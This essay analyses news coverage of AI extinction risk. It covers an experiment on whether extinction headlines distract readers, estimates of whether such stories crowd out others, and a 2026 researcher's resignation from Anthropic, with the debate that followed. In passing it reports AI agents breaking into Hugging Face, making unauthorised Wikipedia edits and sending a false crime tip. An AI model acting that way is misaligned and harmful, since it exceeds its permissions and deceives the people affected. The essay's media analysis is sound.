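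The complaint could mean that people worry less about biased software or faked videos after reading about extinction, or that extinction stories replace stories about those harms in newspapers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

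Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, the second five about its immediate harms, and the third five about its benefits, while the control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

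The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A positive number means that people who read these headlines gave higher ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
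|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
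| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm is negative, though all of them should be if the headlines also distracted people from those harms. The negative estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is larger than most of the other effects, but the third study was bigger and found a small change in the opposite direction. Throughout, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them.

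The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about a month like September 2026, when people who followed the news saw such headlines day after day. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that covers public discussion more broadly, also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate concerns had not fallen while people debated extinction, and had in some cases grown.

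### Space in the newspaper

This evidence doesn't settle whether extinction stories displace others in the newsroom. Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines people saw, whereas an editor has a limited number of reporters and must choose what they work on. Suppose a newspaper prints ten AI stories a week, one about extinction and six about present harms, and after a public warning it prints four about extinction. Its readers still get six stories about present harms if it adds the extra three, but only three if it prints them in place of stories about present harms. In the second case, readers might go on worrying about biased software as much as before, as the participants did, while learning about half as many cases of it.

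To measure displacement, researchers would have to count stories about present harms before and after a wave of warnings. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) comes fairly close. Its coders sorted Swedish articles about AI by the kind of risk they discussed. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Displacement would produce the opposite pattern. But the examples in the study read like opinion pieces, and a newspaper can publish another outside contributor's essay without taking a reporter off a story.

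The 27-country sample gives an upper limit on how far coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of present harms in that period. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI, about 1,181 mentioned existential risk and the other 15,131 did not. If each of the 1,181 had taken the place of one article about present harms, newspapers would otherwise have printed about 8% more of those. The true figure must be lower, since many articles that mention extinction also discuss other harms, and some would have replaced a product announcement. Because the sample covers almost three years, displacement could still have been heavy in a single month.

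### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. In his resignation post on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

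Within about a week, people had viewed the post more than 170 million times, according to Understanding AI. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) described a "tidal wave" of coverage. There is no published count of articles for that month, so this description rests on a very widely shared impression.

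Coxon wasn't the first researcher to leave an AI company over its dangers. The table compares him with two others whom Understanding AI mentions.

| | William Saunders | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company he left | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When he spoke out | 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Reason he gave | He lost faith that OpenAI would decide responsibly on its own | "The world is in peril" from AI and other risks | Both companies were "gambling with our lives" |
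| Had the 2026 break-ins become public? | No | No | Yes |

Saunders made his remarks to a US Senate committee, a prominent venue. Coxon's claim was blunter than the other two and included a date.

### Why his resignation became general news

The break-ins are the most obvious difference. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one suggests there are more. Coxon himself called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, according to the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. An editor could have dismissed Sharma's warning as speculation in February, but by September AI systems had done some of what people like Sharma feared. Still, the Hugging Face attack had been public for almost eight weeks when Coxon resigned, so the incidents alone do not explain the coverage of his resignation.

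Coxon also prepared his announcement well. He announced his decision both on X and in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, from the Polish radio station RMF24. The interview supplied details that other outlets could repeat. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, colleagues were using words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame", and Coxon thought events could be out of control by the end of the following year. An interview with a leading newspaper guarantees some coverage, but Saunders's testimony should have done much the same.

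Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, then replied in public that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and his admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Companies usually play down a departing employee's accusations, but here a senior employee confirmed the central one.

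Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then published a 3,800-word essay and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, although he thought the chance of disaster was "not that high". His remarks appear in Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of the Fox News column. Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* reports that after that, two former safety researchers, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said they had also resigned out of fear. Each statement gave reporters a new article to write, which the 2023 statement had not done after the first day.

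The post's reach on social media is harder to treat as a cause of the coverage, because television appearances must have added to its 170 million views. But the post spread early among people who rarely agree. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, published on 9 September, names the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow News months earlier that reporters tend to swarm to a subject that fills their own timelines, because the whole world seems to be discussing it.

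Politics probably did more to prolong the wave of coverage than to start it. The Fox News column about a tidal wave went online at three in the morning on 14 September, so coverage was already heavy by then. The same day, President Trump called the push for caution a "hoax" and a "scam", according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Two days later, Germany's public radio reported that his attorney general, Todd Blanche, had called the warnings an attempt to influence the congressional elections (Deutschlandfunk's *US-Justizminister Blanche sieht politische Motive hinter Warnungen vor KI-Risiken* (2026)). Politicians may have helped to start the wave by sharing Coxon's post in the first hours, before the open political fight began.

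Several Fox hosts followed Trump and compared fears about AI to warnings about climate change and the pandemic, so some of the month's AI safety stories mocked the danger.

Three resignations are too few to show how much each cause contributed. Anger about data centres had already made many Americans critical of the industry, and OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem on the day Coxon resigned. The most likely explanation is that the break-ins made editors willing to take him seriously, and that his colleagues' agreement then turned his post into a story about the whole industry.

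### What changed at NPR

Brett Neely, who oversees AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, described the effect on his newsroom in NPR's *For reporters covering AI*, broadcast in October. He said the pace had changed, and both the audience and NPR's own news programmes wanted more AI stories. He did not think his team covered the subject differently, though they were explaining the basics more. The week after the resignation, for example, he edited a conversation about why people fear for humanity at all and how much of that fear is hyperbole.

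Neely also said his team had been slow to cover the Hugging Face attack. They didn't grasp how serious it was when the first information came out, and they took a few days to respond in a way he was happy with. He blamed this partly on the information arriving in "dribs and drabs". NPR had the news and an editor who specialised in AI, so the delay came from uncertainty about what had happened, and there was no sign that a sponsor was involved.

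His account is also relevant to displacement, because he said his team was trying to cover harms that people already feel as well as large, theoretical risks. That same week NPR announced its grant from the Tarbell Center, and Neely said that funders had no say in what NPR covered. The grant came a month after the resignation, so it can't explain the increase in September. His account is also one editor's description of his own team, not a count of what it broadcast.

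### Was the press repeating hype?

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argues that it was. He points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave no evidence that AI was about to kill everyone. In Bode's view, talk of doom makes companies' software look more powerful than it is, makes it easier to pass laws that protect the biggest firms, and distracts the public from pollution and harm to workers. He adds that it brings outlets clicks without requiring them to challenge anyone powerful.

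Bode is right that Coxon offered little proof of the danger. But Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what AI researchers believe, which reporters could check by asking them. Hubinger's reply confirmed that at least one senior researcher believes it. Much of the coverage was weak because it treated this belief as showing that the danger was likely, which needs separate evidence. Bode also exaggerates when he says the press told people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Coxon's warnings about hacking, persuasion and biological weapons don't depend on machines being aware.

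Other critics thought journalists did not understand the subject well enough. The Fox News column says that reporters have little idea how serious the threat is, since the experts themselves disagree. Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), in the *Irish Times*, complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers. *The Guardian* later asked specialists about six dramatic claims, and the Russian newspaper MK summarised their replies in *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026). Amodei had warned on 12 September that a swarm of bots might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Gary Marcus, a long-standing AI sceptic, called the idea absurd. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, called it strange nonsense, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into his company.

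Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told the newspaper that such percentages are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute a 10% chance of extinction. Her objection is a good reason for reporters not to present Hubinger's figure as a measurement, but a weaker reason for leaving out the subject, because governments have to prepare for rare disasters whose probability nobody can measure either.

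AI Central's *Profitable Panic* compares news coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes. Newspapers report the rare failures and never the millions of uneventful flights, so readers overestimate the danger. One of its examples is an Anthropic model that sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, where a spam filter caught it. The comparison works well for everyday harms but less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a long record of normal operation can't show that the first one is far off. Aviation investigators also study near misses, partly because nobody died in them.

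### Who gains from the alarm

Some critics say Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would freeze their lead over smaller competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the two companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. A writer in *The Blaze*, a conservative outlet, accused the *New York Times* of presenting AI as a doomsday device and Amodei as a champion of safety, while ignoring questions about monopoly. *Popular Science* had reported similar suspicions about the extinction statement in 2023.

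A company can profit from rules that burden its rivals more, but an advertisement for AI would be unlikely to say that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building, as Hubinger did. The National Memo also reports that when Altman called for a slowdown, he announced that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until 2027. The industry was also divided. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of Armageddon as irresponsible. Coxon said that this was not a marketing stunt and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

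A company's motive for warning of a danger is separate from whether the danger is real. Cigarette companies had a motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, and they were wrong. An AI company that gains from saying its products are dangerous could still be right, and readers need to know about both the gain and the evidence.

### Was the campaign coordinated?

PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, presents the resignation as the launch of a planned campaign. It relies on the investigative writer Parker Thayer, who traced how quickly well-known people shared the post. That speed is weak evidence of planning, because any post that reaches 170 million views has to spread quickly. The piece also links the episode to a long list of supposed panics, including climate change and Covid.

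*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a fuller account that partly supports the critics. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people, including researchers at non-profits, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified his statements. So he had help, and the newspaper interview must have taken some arranging. But most people who resign in public would ask for advice first, and the people he asked had been saying the same thing openly for years.

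The *Washington Post* reported that critics had "little evidence" for calling Coxon a plant, and that he denied working with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The blogger Ann Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noticed that this wording doesn't rule out help from individuals, or from organisations afterwards, and the account of his asking friends for advice is consistent with that. Her title quotes his reply to the accusation. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Giving up the shares makes a purely financial motive less likely, though it doesn't prove him right about AI.

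### Whether the attention lasted

The subject was still in the news a month later. AI Central's list for early October includes a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a Senate bill on AI agents. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, also disclosed unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents. Investigations and bills tend to keep political reporters covering a subject.

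Much less is known about November and December, for which no count of coverage seems to exist. On 1 December the website Lawfare released a podcast, *Covering AI* (Drew 2026), in which a reporter from NBC News and one from The Information discussed their work and the stories they thought deserved more coverage. This is weak evidence of neglect, because specialists on any subject would probably say the same, and one podcast can't show whether general newspapers had turned to other subjects.

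There were reasons to expect coverage to decline. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess in September, and Understanding AI wrote that any AI law was unlikely to pass before the new year. Congressional elections in November would also have competed for political reporters' time. Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest fades once people see what a solution would cost, and a pause in AI development would be expensive for many investors. But the cycle also predicts that attention stays above its old level, which a count ending at Christmas could not test.

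### What the jump implies about advertising

Coverage rose within days, but the commercial ties between AI companies and publishers can hardly have changed in that time, because the largest licensing contracts run for years. No published figures cover AI companies' advertising in those weeks, but nothing suggests that they stopped buying it. The *Wall Street Journal* published Coxon's accusations against OpenAI while OpenAI was reportedly paying the paper's owner, News Corp, about $50 million a year. Advertising and licensing money therefore can't have been blocking coverage of the subject completely.

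Together, the two waves of coverage make it even less plausible that money from AI companies blocked such stories completely. The companies were paying publishers far more in 2026 than in 2023, yet by most accounts the second wave was bigger. If money had been the main obstacle, the second wave should have been smaller. But real break-ins also contributed to the second wave.

None of this rules out a smaller effect. Suppose that without commercial ties, an outlet would have printed ten AI safety stories in August and 100 in September, but caution about advertisers removes a fifth of them each month. The outlet then prints eight in August and 80 in September. Coverage grows tenfold either way, so the growth can't be used to tell whether caution about advertisers reduced the number of stories.

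Coverage can even jump suddenly because advertisers mattered before. In the invented example of an investigation into skipped safety tests, an editor who feared losing advertising dropped the story because its costs of $17,000 exceeded its benefits of $15,000. If public interest triples the value of the audience from $9,000 to $27,000, the benefits rise to $33,000 and the editor runs the story, even though the advertiser's influence has not changed.

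The criticism in the September coverage was also unusually safe to publish. An editor had little reason to expect Anthropic to cancel its advertising over a warning that its chief executive largely endorsed. The fear of losing advertising revenue should matter most for stories that a company wants to keep quiet, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them once Hubinger and Amodei had publicly agreed with him.
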